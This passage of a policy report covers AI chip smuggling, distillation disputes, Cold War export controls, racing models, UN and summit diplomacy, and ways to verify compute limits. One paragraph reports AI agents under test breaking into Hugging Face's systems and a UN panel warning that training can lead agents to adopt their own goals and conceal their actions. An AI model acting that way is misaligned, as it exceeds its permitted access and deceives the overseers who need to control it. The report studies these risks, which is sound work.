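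Estimates of the total number of smuggled chips depend most on the share that investigators discover. With 200,000 confirmed smuggled chips, the total would be 250,000 if investigators had caught 80% of the trade, but 2 million if they had caught 10%. Epoch used a middle value of 25%, partly because investigators catch about a quarter of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud, though nobody knows whether chip smuggling resembles either.

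Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) put the number for 2024 at about 140,000 chips, and the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total for both years at 452,000 H100 equivalents. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

Customs records are a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but this gap is large, and servers can contain restricted chips. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese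 government records to identify universities and research institutes that probably acquired restricted Nvidia chips directly.

Nvidia, which has an interest in playing down smuggling, calls it "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Epoch's middle estimate is that smuggled chips provide only about 3% of the world's AI computing power, which is a small amount for Nvidia but a large one for China.

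Renting may matter about as much as smuggling. Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS estimate, thinks the two together probably supply almost half of China's AI computing power. They can be hard to tell apart, as in the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to November 2025 and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Outsiders cannot tell whether any were smuggled, because the controls did not require anyone to track the chips.

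### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, developers put many questions to a stronger "teacher" model, keep the useful answers and train a "student" model to produce similar ones. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They had another OpenAI model translate the answers, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to improve an Alibaba model.

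The method appeals to companies that are short of chips because they can reuse an answer many times after another company has used its computing power to produce it. The student model does not learn everything the teacher can do, and training it still takes computing power. But the method weakens export controls, and customs officers cannot prevent this because the American company sells the answers itself.

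On 8 September 2026 the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale". The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) says they extracted billions of tokens, or pieces of text, through millions of requests to American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly hid their identity behind resellers called transfer stations and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies advised American companies to share information about suspicious accounts and to give suspected copiers subtly altered answers.

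The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique but objected to its scale, the hidden identities and the breach of the American companies' terms of use. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competitors, but breaking these terms does not by itself break a law.

Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek copied several models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but these include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had already released the first version of R1, one of the models it allegedly trained this way, in January 2025. The company could have used the newer American models for later versions, so the error does not disprove the accusation, but it is a reason to be careful with the specifics.

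China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). In July Beijing had made a similar accusation against US AI firms (AFP, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026). Chinese officials took a milder line at a private meeting in Chengdu that month. According to Reuters, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments.

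An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which show that distillation is common but not how much it has contributed to China's progress. The advisory's figures are not enough to work this out either. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 10 billion copied tokens would be less than 0.1% of the total. But a small set of well-chosen answers can have a large effect late in training, when a model learns to reason through problems. Only the companies could measure the effect, by training the same model with and without the copied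 data.

American companies could regain much of their lead by guarding their models better if copying is the main cause of China's progress, but stricter account checks would achieve little if Chinese engineers are responsible for most of it. The United States also worries about who uses the results of copying. Chinese military researchers have trained defence systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), which draws on more than 80 papers and patents.

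### CoCom, the Cold War export committee

The United States has tried before to deny technology to a rival. In 1949 it and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep military and dual-use goods from the Soviet bloc. CoCom eventually had 17 members, including Japan and most of NATO. It had no treaty, and each government enforced the shared lists of controlled goods under its own law. Any member could veto another's request to sell a listed item.

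A 1951 law threatened to end American aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, though presidents preferred to grant exceptions. When aid declined, the United States relied more on its technology to put pressure on its allies, because European companies needed American permission to re-export American parts.

US pressure worked badly when allies thought the demands went too far. CoCom limited trade with China more strictly than trade with the Soviet Union until 1957, when Britain dropped the extra limits and other members followed. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Even Margaret Thatcher's government ordered British firms to ignore him, and he gave up within five months.

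Companies also evaded CoCom's export controls. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly sold a Leningrad shipyard computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. After the sale became public in 1987, the United States banned Toshiba Machine's products for three years, and Japan tightened its export laws. It is unclear how much the machines helped, because Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

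Soviet computing stayed years behind, though central planning was probably as much to blame as the embargo. In the late 1960s Soviet leaders decided to copy IBM's machines and gave up several promising designs of their own. The Shanghai researchers similarly warned that relying too much on distillation could leave Chinese developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and gives no member a veto over another's exports, so the United States had to negotiate separately with the Netherlands and Japan in early 2023 to restrict chipmaking machines. These controls cost allies more than CoCom did, because Western companies sold little to the Soviet Union, while sales to China made up more than a third of the Dutch company ASML's revenue in 2024.

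### Does a lead make the leader safer?

Defenders of the controls argue that a country with a comfortable lead has time to test its systems properly. A 2022 model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe supports part of this argument. Hatz summarises it as combining the security dilemma of a nuclear arms race with the uncertainty of a patent race. In the model, each state weighs the power it would gain from a technology against the danger of a catastrophe, nobody knows who will succeed, and the first to succeed gains an advantage. One result is that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous.

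A simpler example with invented numbers shows why. A developer can release a system now, with a 20% chance of disaster, or test it for six more months and cut the chance to 5%. A successful release is worth 100, a disaster is worth −100, and losing the race is worth 0. Releasing now is therefore worth 80 − 20 = 60 on average. Releasing after testing is worth 95 − 5 = 90 if no rival releases first, so if q is the chance that one does, waiting is worth 90(1 − q). This is more than 60 only if q is below one-third. A developer far ahead, with a q of 5%, expects 85.5 from waiting and tests the system, while one in a close race, with a q of 50%, expects only 45 and releases it untested.

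Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also found that safety research can increase danger. In the example, if q is 25%, the developer waits and accepts a 5% risk. A new technique then cuts the risk of an immediate release from 20% to 10% but doesn't change the risk from a system that has had six months of testing. Releasing now becomes worth 80, against 67.5 for waiting, so the developer releases early and accepts a 10% risk instead of 5%.

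Export controls help in this example if they lower q for the leader and the leader spends its extra time on safety. Trump's reluctance to add guardrails makes it doubtful that the United States would use the time this way. The country behind faces a high q and has more reason to cut corners, so controls that leak enough to keep it in the race could leave both sides in danger. If leads last only months, as Abiri argues, the first to succeed may gain less than it does in the model, and both sides would have less reason to hurry.

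Making a loss less damaging can also make waiting attractive. If losing were worth 50 instead of 0, perhaps because the winner had credibly promised to share the benefits, waiting would be worth 90 − 40q. The developer would then wait whenever q was below 75%, even in an evenly matched race.

### A bargaining chip or a reason for suspicion

Some defenders of the controls also hope they will persuade China to negotiate, because it might accept limits on AI in order to get chips. The rare-earth truce shows that the two countries can agree to ease restrictions on each other. So far, however, the United States has not asked for restraint on AI in return for chips, and when it allowed sales of the H200 to China, it demanded a quarter of the revenue instead.

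Critics reply that the controls push China to build its own chip industry and confirm its leaders' suspicion that the United States wants to hold the country back. China's reluctance to buy the H20 fits this view. But China wanted independence before the controls, and had set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014. The controls also slow that effort, because Chinese factories cannot buy ASML's best machines. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 of them that year. That is fewer than Epoch's middle estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2025.

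"Chips for Peace", a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe covered in Hatz's review, would use chips to reward cooperation. Member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and limit non-members' access to chips. Like the Montreal Protocol, it combines trade restrictions on non-members with benefits for members. American controls restrict China's access to chips but don't specify what China could do about AI safety to regain it. The United States would struggle to make such an offer credible after so many reversals, and it would need some way to check that China was keeping its side of the deal, possibly through the chips themselves.

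## The United Nations process and the AI summits

Export controls exclude some countries, while two other efforts aimed to bring rival states and those outside the rivalry into joint discussions. Britain began a series of AI summits in 2023, and the United Nations later created a scientific panel and an annual meeting open to all its members. None of them can compel a state or a company to do anything.

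### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The first summit met in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. Its declaration warned that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Both the United States and China signed it, although some British politicians had objected to inviting China.

| Summit | Who endorsed the declaration | Who stayed out | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None of the governments present | Dangers of frontier AI |
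| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | China | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 governments and organisations | United States, Britain | Investment, access and sustainability |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations | None of the leading AI powers | Access and economic development |

In Paris the hosts replaced "safety" with "action" in the summit's title, and President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. Chesterman reports that many attendees thought the summit resembled a trade show. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) attributed the American and British refusals to sign to a hands-off approach to AI. That explanation is consistent with Vice President Vance's speech against heavy regulation, but it fits Britain less well, because the British government complained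 that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not cover national security adequately.

In New Delhi, Indian conglomerates announced plans to spend about $210 billion on data centres and related projects. On 20 February the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026) reports that he urged other countries to build on American technology instead. Common Dreams, an American news site, expected the United States not to sign the declaration, but the country signed the next day. The declaration consisted of general aims and voluntary projects, so signing it was easy to reconcile with Kratsios's speech.

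Support for the declarations tripled in just over two years while their content became weaker. This fits the consensus model of the Geneva weapons talks, where a text has to satisfy even the most reluctant government. The change of subject was partly a retreat from safety, but it also reflected the interests of most countries. They do not build frontier models, so a declaration about the dangers of these models gives them little to do, while access to chips, data and training affects them directly.

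### A treaty that leaves out defence

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has produced the main binding treaty on AI. Its members negotiated the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States and Japan, and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Governments that join must ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use, and must give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect them.

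The convention does not apply to national defence, which the Council's founding statute of 1949 had already put outside its work. Negotiators also exempted activities that protect national security, though states must still respect international law when carrying them out. Each government can choose to apply the treaty's rules directly to private companies or to deal with them by "other appropriate measures". The treaty therefore places the fewest obligations on armed forces, intelligence agencies and AI companies, the groups most important to the rivalry between states.

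The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, but a year later no government had ratified it. China took no part in the negotiations. President Trump rejects global regulation of AI and is unlikely to pursue ratification. Parties to the treaty will report to one another on how they apply it, but it has no court or inspectors of its own.

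### Who belongs to the main initiatives

*Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, examined the drafting of this convention and six other initiatives: the principles of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and of the G20, the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, a statement by G7 ministers and a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI. It found that seven countries took part in all seven initiatives and 118 in none. Chesterman, the advisory body's principal researcher, gives the number that took part in none as "fully a hundred".

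The first number is weaker evidence of exclusion than it seems, because only G7 members could sign the G7 statement, so at most seven countries could have belonged to everything. The 118 countries are better evidence. They were mostly poorer and made up about three-fifths of the UN's 193 members. The count left out UN texts such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and it predates the Paris and New Delhi declarations, so it would be lower today.

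### How the UN created a panel and a dialogue

UN members responded in September 2024 with the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. It provided for a new scientific panel and a regular dialogue among governments. The advisory body had also recommended a global fund for AI, but Chesterman recalls that governments had no appetite for ambitious institutions "and even less money". In the compact, states committed to making their digital laws consistent with human rights, but only "called on" companies to respect those rights.

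The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus on 26 August 2025, and limited their work to non-military uses of AI. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and review existing research. The dialogue meets once a year, and companies, researchers and campaign groups can attend alongside governments.

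The United States did not block the resolution, but a month later it was the only country to criticise the Dialogue at its launch, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. On 12 February 2026 the United States forced a vote on the Panel's membership and lost 117 to 2. The table draws on the arguments recorded in the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* and on statements governments made in Geneva in July.

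| | Vote on the Panel | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | The Panel and Dialogue exceed the UN's mandate, and the UN should not stifle technologies that decide strategic competition |
| China | For | The UN should be the main channel, and the Panel should give priority to helping countries build capacity |
| EU members | For | The Panel must be independent, and rules on AI should rest on human rights law |
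| Group of 77 | Members that voted were for, except Paraguay (against) and Tunisia (abstained); some did not vote | AI is first of all a development issue |

The Group of 77 is a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that often speaks jointly with China. Russia voted in favour, as did American allies in Europe and Asia, according to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because it objected to the Russian expert, who it said managed a state-owned bank. Another 72 members did not vote, so the result is better evidence of the United States' isolation than of how much other countries cared about the Panel.

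### What the Panel has published

The Panel's preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026 and covered seven areas, from the science of AI to its effects on jobs, security and human rights. It described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may get clear evidence too late. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chairs the Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, said science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

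A shorter brief followed on 21 September, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during the summer. The Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the findings. The experts saw an immediate lesson about neglected cybersecurity, but were more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. They also warned that a local failure could spread across borders and might become a matter of collective security.

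The Panel depends on trust, so doubts about its members can weaken it. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported close links between the Panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such links are hard to avoid because many people who understand frontier models have worked with the companies that build them or with those companies' funders. Britain had asked the Panel in February to publish its procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements.

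The Panel also repeats some earlier work. The Bletchley summit commissioned a scientific review, which Bengio also leads. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, with advisers nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The Panel adds a wider membership and the General Assembly's mandate more than new science.

### Two days in Geneva

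The first Global Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports delegations from 163 countries. Estimates of total attendance range from 2,200 to more than 4,200 people, perhaps because some include people at other AI meetings in Geneva that week.

The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, identified four areas of "emerging convergence" in a summary they wrote; governments did not negotiate a declaration. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas as AI's promise for development, the need to close gaps in computing power and skills, respect for human rights (especially the protection of children), and the need for cooperation.

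The agreement on human rights looks doubtful. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, compared the written statements and found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in those of Japan, Turkey, and the Group of 77 and China. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all mentioned human rights. Leaving human rights out does not mean opposing them, and Uruguay also read out the Group of 77's statement, but a phrase that such a large bloc omits is a weak basis for common rules. The analysis found more promise in access to AI, which came up repeatedly and might lead to commitments. It found very little on which forum should prevent AI from threatening peace.

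The United States sent an assistant-secretary-level official from its Commerce Department, while China sent senior officials to several events. Guancha, a Chinese news site, took this comparison from *The Christian Science Monitor*. A Kenyan campaigner told the *Monitor* that her group used to hold online meetings in the afternoon so that Americans could join, but now held them in the morning to suit China. That week, the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, started a group to write standards for trustworthy AI agents. The American government had approved the group but not joined it.

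In the most concrete proposal from Geneva, which was also technical, Costa Rica called for countries to agree by 2027 on common terms, comparable risk categories and compatible ways to report incidents. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) considers this achievable even while the great powers quarrel, because such measures are not openly political. It adds that the process cannot impose binding limits on the United States or China.

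### China's organisation and America's coalition

Both powers are also building their own groups. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang opened China's annual AI conference by proposing a global AI cooperation organisation, possibly with headquarters in Shanghai, according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. May Change Strategy in Its Battle With China*. The proposed World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) would help developing countries get access to AI and coordinate national rules. China said it would work out the arrangements with any countries that wanted to join, and President Xi promoted the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders that November.

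The guests at the 2026 conference suggest where China looks for partners. According to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), Xi gave the opening speech, and the president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand attended. Attending does not make a country a member, but Thailand is among the countries for which the new American rule requires chip licences, so it has a reason to want a second supplier.

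The American alternative is Pax Silica, a coalition that cooperates on chips, minerals and other parts of the AI supply chain. Its members include Britain and Japan, and India joined during the New Delhi summit. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an American official, offered partners "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, as an alternative to trying to build every part of the technology at home (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

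Outsiders disagree about China's motives. Just Security, an American legal journal, describes China's plan for AI governance as part of the country's effort to present itself as the champion of multilateralism, in contrast to American export controls. China's ambassador in Geneva said countries should be free to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”*, 2026). In the same speech he called the UN the main channel for cooperation, which fits poorly with China's founding of a separate organisation in Shanghai. The offer may still be worth considering for a poorer country, whatever the motive, because competition between two suppliers can improve the terms it gets from both.

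### Power, crisis and exclusion

Chesterman doubts that any of these bodies can become strong without a shock. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the UN followed the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency followed Hiroshima. He accepts the Montreal Protocol as an example of swift action, but sees no consensus on AI and even less willingness to act together. Chatham House likewise expects durable rules only when a crisis makes inaction worse than coordination.

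The Basel Committee, which central bankers founded within months of Herstatt's failure, fits this view. But a crisis can also make countries cooperate less. When Claude Mythos Preview raised fears about cyberattacks, the Trump administration responded with a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, using classified tests. It also restricted foreign access to Mythos, which reduced sharing with allies.

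The legal scholar Matthijs Maas is more hopeful. In *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), the book Chesterman was reviewing, he rejects the idea that AI's future is either too uncertain or too inevitable to govern. He argues that overlapping bodies let governments try different approaches and learn from each other, and that a small group can agree on a norm that others later accept. Maas doubts that states can ban AI techniques, since most are dual-use, and prefers limits on specific capabilities or uses, such as AI in nuclear command. Chesterman objects that building such governance takes time and that Maas never identifies who would build it.

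The pledge on nuclear decisions supports both Maas's and Chesterman's arguments. Three governments made it in 2022, and China accepted a version two years later, much as Maas would expect. But it spread because the most powerful states saw that they would give up little by making it, as Chesterman's argument suggests.

For many poorer states, the problem is that they are excluded. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, warned in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that these countries risk depending on foreign systems trained on their own data. The Group of 77 (2026) asked for lasting help with building institutions and for new sources of voluntary finance, and proposed judging the Dialogue by how many countries gain technology and funds. Rich countries have a practical as well as a moral reason to include poorer states.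 Criminals look for places with weak enforcement, as the scam compounds in Cambodia and Myanmar show, so rich countries need these governments' help.

Taking part may not give countries much influence, though. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes a meeting where participants asked for more than symbolic inclusion and raised the shortage of money. Admitting 118 more countries also doesn't change what the United States and China are willing to accept.

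### Results without compulsion

The clearest practical result of the summits was a set of company pledges. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu (now Z.AI), promised to publish the level of risk at which they would refuse to develop or release a model. Four more joined later, and by March 2025 about a dozen of the 20 had published such a policy. The EU's code of practice for makers of general-purpose AI later called for similar documents. The code is also voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which brings part of the Seoul pledge closer to law. Some companies had written their policies before Seoul and would probably have kept them without the summit.

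Governments also founded institutes to test models, beginning with Britain and the United States at the time of the Bletchley summit. Several of these institutes have since run joint tests. This cooperation works without China, and it continued after Britain and the United States dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names.

The Panel could also change what governments believe about the payoffs, which could lead them to prefer mutual restraint without being threatened. In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, racing ahead while others hold back is worth 5 and mutual restraint is worth 3. If racing ahead also carries a chance x of a disaster worth −5, its expected value is 5(1 − x) − 5x, or 5 − 10x, which is less than 3 once x is above 20%. A government that puts the chance at 10% still expects to gain by racing, but if it is persuaded that the chance is 25%, it will prefer mutual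 restraint.

The Panel has not given governments a number of this kind. In its September brief, it did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat uncertainty as a sign of safety. The Panel's ability to persuade governments depends on whether they trust it, and the United States, where much of the most advanced AI is built, voted against the Panel before it had published anything.

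## Proposals to verify limits on AI development

Even if governments came to prefer mutual restraint on frontier AI, each would want evidence that its rivals were holding back. Most proposals for providing that evidence focus on chips, for the same reasons that export controls do.

### What a treaty would limit

The usual proposal is a ceiling on the size of a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a chip performs. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, accept that this is an indirect measure of danger. They prefer it to tests of a model's abilities, which can miss dangers nobody thought to test for. A ceiling also lets governments intervene before the model exists. But training methods improve, so a run of a given size produces a more capable model each year, and officials would have to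 keep lowering the ceiling.

A treaty could also restrict deployment or certain kinds of research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes restricting dangerous research as well as large training runs. Limits on deployment and research are harder to check, because inspectors would need to know what a model is doing or what researchers are working on. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by giving it more computing power for each answer, and Ansari found no comprehensive plan for governing this.

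*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a weaker bargain, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without capping their size. Each would gain some warning of what the other was building. But the country in the lead would have little reason to agree if it expected even a short lead to become permanent.

Under any of these rules, inspectors would want to know how many chips a country has, how it connects them, how busy they are and what they are computing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three tasks: making sure that known data centres follow the rules, that new chips go only to those data centres, and that no large stock of older chips remains outside them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first of these to fail as the limit on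 computing power gets lower.

### From chip registers to whistleblowers

Ansari's taxonomy rates 20 hardware methods on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The methods a treaty would need most are the least mature. The ratings are based on one author's reading of published papers, not on tests.

Counting chips is close to practical. A register would give each advanced chip a number and track it from the factory to a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work for new chips because few companies make them and only three make the fast memory the chips need. Existing chips are harder to trace. There are about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Public sources identify which companies own 15.7 million of them, but researchers have located the buildings that house only 15% of the total.

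A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending the chip a coded question and timing the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari expects this method to be ready soon and cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) adds a simpler method, in which officials ask an owner at short notice to return some randomly chosen chips. If 2% of a large company's chips had gone missing, a request for 100 would have an 87% chance of including at least one of them. Neither method would find a chip that was never on the register. Governments could try both on export controls before relying on them in a treaty.

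Inspectors could start visiting data centres today to compare the machines with the owner's declaration and install cameras and seals. But they could not see what the chips were computing, and visits take a lot of staff. Stricter inspections, with short-notice visits, constant monitoring and laboratory tests that destroy sample chips, are not yet feasible.

Power use can help to reveal undeclared sites. A data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) around the clock and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. In one study of satellite images, software recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. At 1 MW, a data centre's cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. Electricity records show a steady load, but a cryptocurrency mine or a smelter can produce a similar one. Officials can use these methods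 now for a rough search, although Ansari found no study of how often they raise false alarms. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

Engineers could also build checks into the chips. A meter would count operations, and a chip without a valid licence would slow down or stop. One design, which would take up less than 1% of an H100, repeats a small security circuit 10,000 times across the chip so that disabling one copy achieves little. Nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that, in roughly 2032 to 2034. Chipmaking could eventually spread to too many countries for a few companies to impose the design on everyone. This could happen by about 2032 on Ansari's pessimistic assumptions, or around 2036 on the optimistic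 ones.

A government with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a single chip. Ansari replies that doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical, and that inspectors need only be able to detect the tampering afterwards. A harder problem is that China would have to trust chips designed by American companies, including any switch that can turn them off. Some designs would require several governments to approve each licence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that passes between a cluster and the outside world, which would avoid the need for trusted chips. Inspectors would still have to work out from the recording whether the computing was allowed.

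Inspectors might also be able to check a training run without seeing the model. In a scheme that Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, the system regularly saves a copy of the half-trained model and gives inspectors a short code calculated from it. The code does not reveal the copy, but it would no longer match if anyone altered the copy. Inspectors later pick a few stretches of the run at random, and a computer that both sides trust repeats the training from one saved copy to the next. A mismatch would expose a false account of the run. The scheme cannot reveal a run that nobody declared. No one has yet shown that a version for large models is both secure and efficient.

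Whistleblowers can report what sensors miss, such as a secret project or its purpose. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would protect them. Whistleblowing needs no new technology, but it depends on employees who know enough and can speak safely, and small sites employ few people. Reports can also come late. The senior scientist who exposed the Soviet germ weapons network defected about 15 years after it began.

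### How many chips could a country hide?

Companies rarely publish the size of their largest training runs, so this estimate assumes a round figure of 10^27 FLOP for 2026. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If training uses 40% of this, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days. Completing the run in that time would require about 290,000 chips and, at roughly one kilowatt each, 290 MW of power. Newer chips are faster, so a developer would need fewer of them.

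The table repeats the calculation for the ceilings in four proposals, including Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

| Largest run allowed (FLOP) | Proposal | H100s needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | 290 | 0.3 MW |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 2,900 | 2.9 MW |
| 10^27 | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 290,000 | 290 MW |

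A single site for the largest run would be 29 times the size that satellites can reliably detect. Sites for the two smaller runs would fall below that size, so the stricter ceilings are much harder to enforce.

By one count that Koopmanschap and Barten use, China has 1.12 million chips. If these were all H100s, a 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP would need about 26% of them, and inspectors would probably notice that many missing. But if inspectors accounted for 99% of the chips, the missing 11,000 could still complete a run of about 4 × 10^25 FLOP in the same time. That is far below the highest ceiling in the table, but four times the middle one and 40 times the lowest.

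The stock of chips is also uncertain. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips, 290,000, is enough for the largest training run. The chips would still need buildings and electricity, and Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to conceal 100,000 H100s in one place, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. Developers have also trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, though it is unclear whether this approach can keep up with frontier models.

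### Two tests for a dual-use technology

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, suggest two ways to judge whether rivals can agree to limit a technology. The first is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, because uses that are hard to tell apart require closer inspections. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use it, because inspectors of a widespread technology are likely to see other secrets. The table gives examples from the 24 technologies in the study.

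| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | Long-range missiles: states have many ways to check | Warships: states rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Military use is hard to recognise | Nuclear material: states accept intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a complete ban on anti-satellite weapons, because spacecraft built for other missions could also attack satellites. Inspectors could have examined the spacecraft, but officials thought this would reveal too much about American forces and civilian space technology.

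Limits on AI are hard to verify because the same software can serve a hospital or an army, and an inspector might have to look inside it to find out which. Armed forces and companies are also adopting AI for so many purposes that each inspection could expose something unrelated to the treaty.

Daley replies that frontier computing is easier to observe than software, because a large cluster is a visible industrial site. A ceiling on all large training runs would also make the first test less important, since inspectors would need to distinguish training from other computing, not military runs from civilian ones. Ansari reports that software has done this with 95% accuracy when operators cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to deceive it. If it wrongly flagged 5% of innocent jobs, it would produce 50 false alarms for every 1,000 such jobs.

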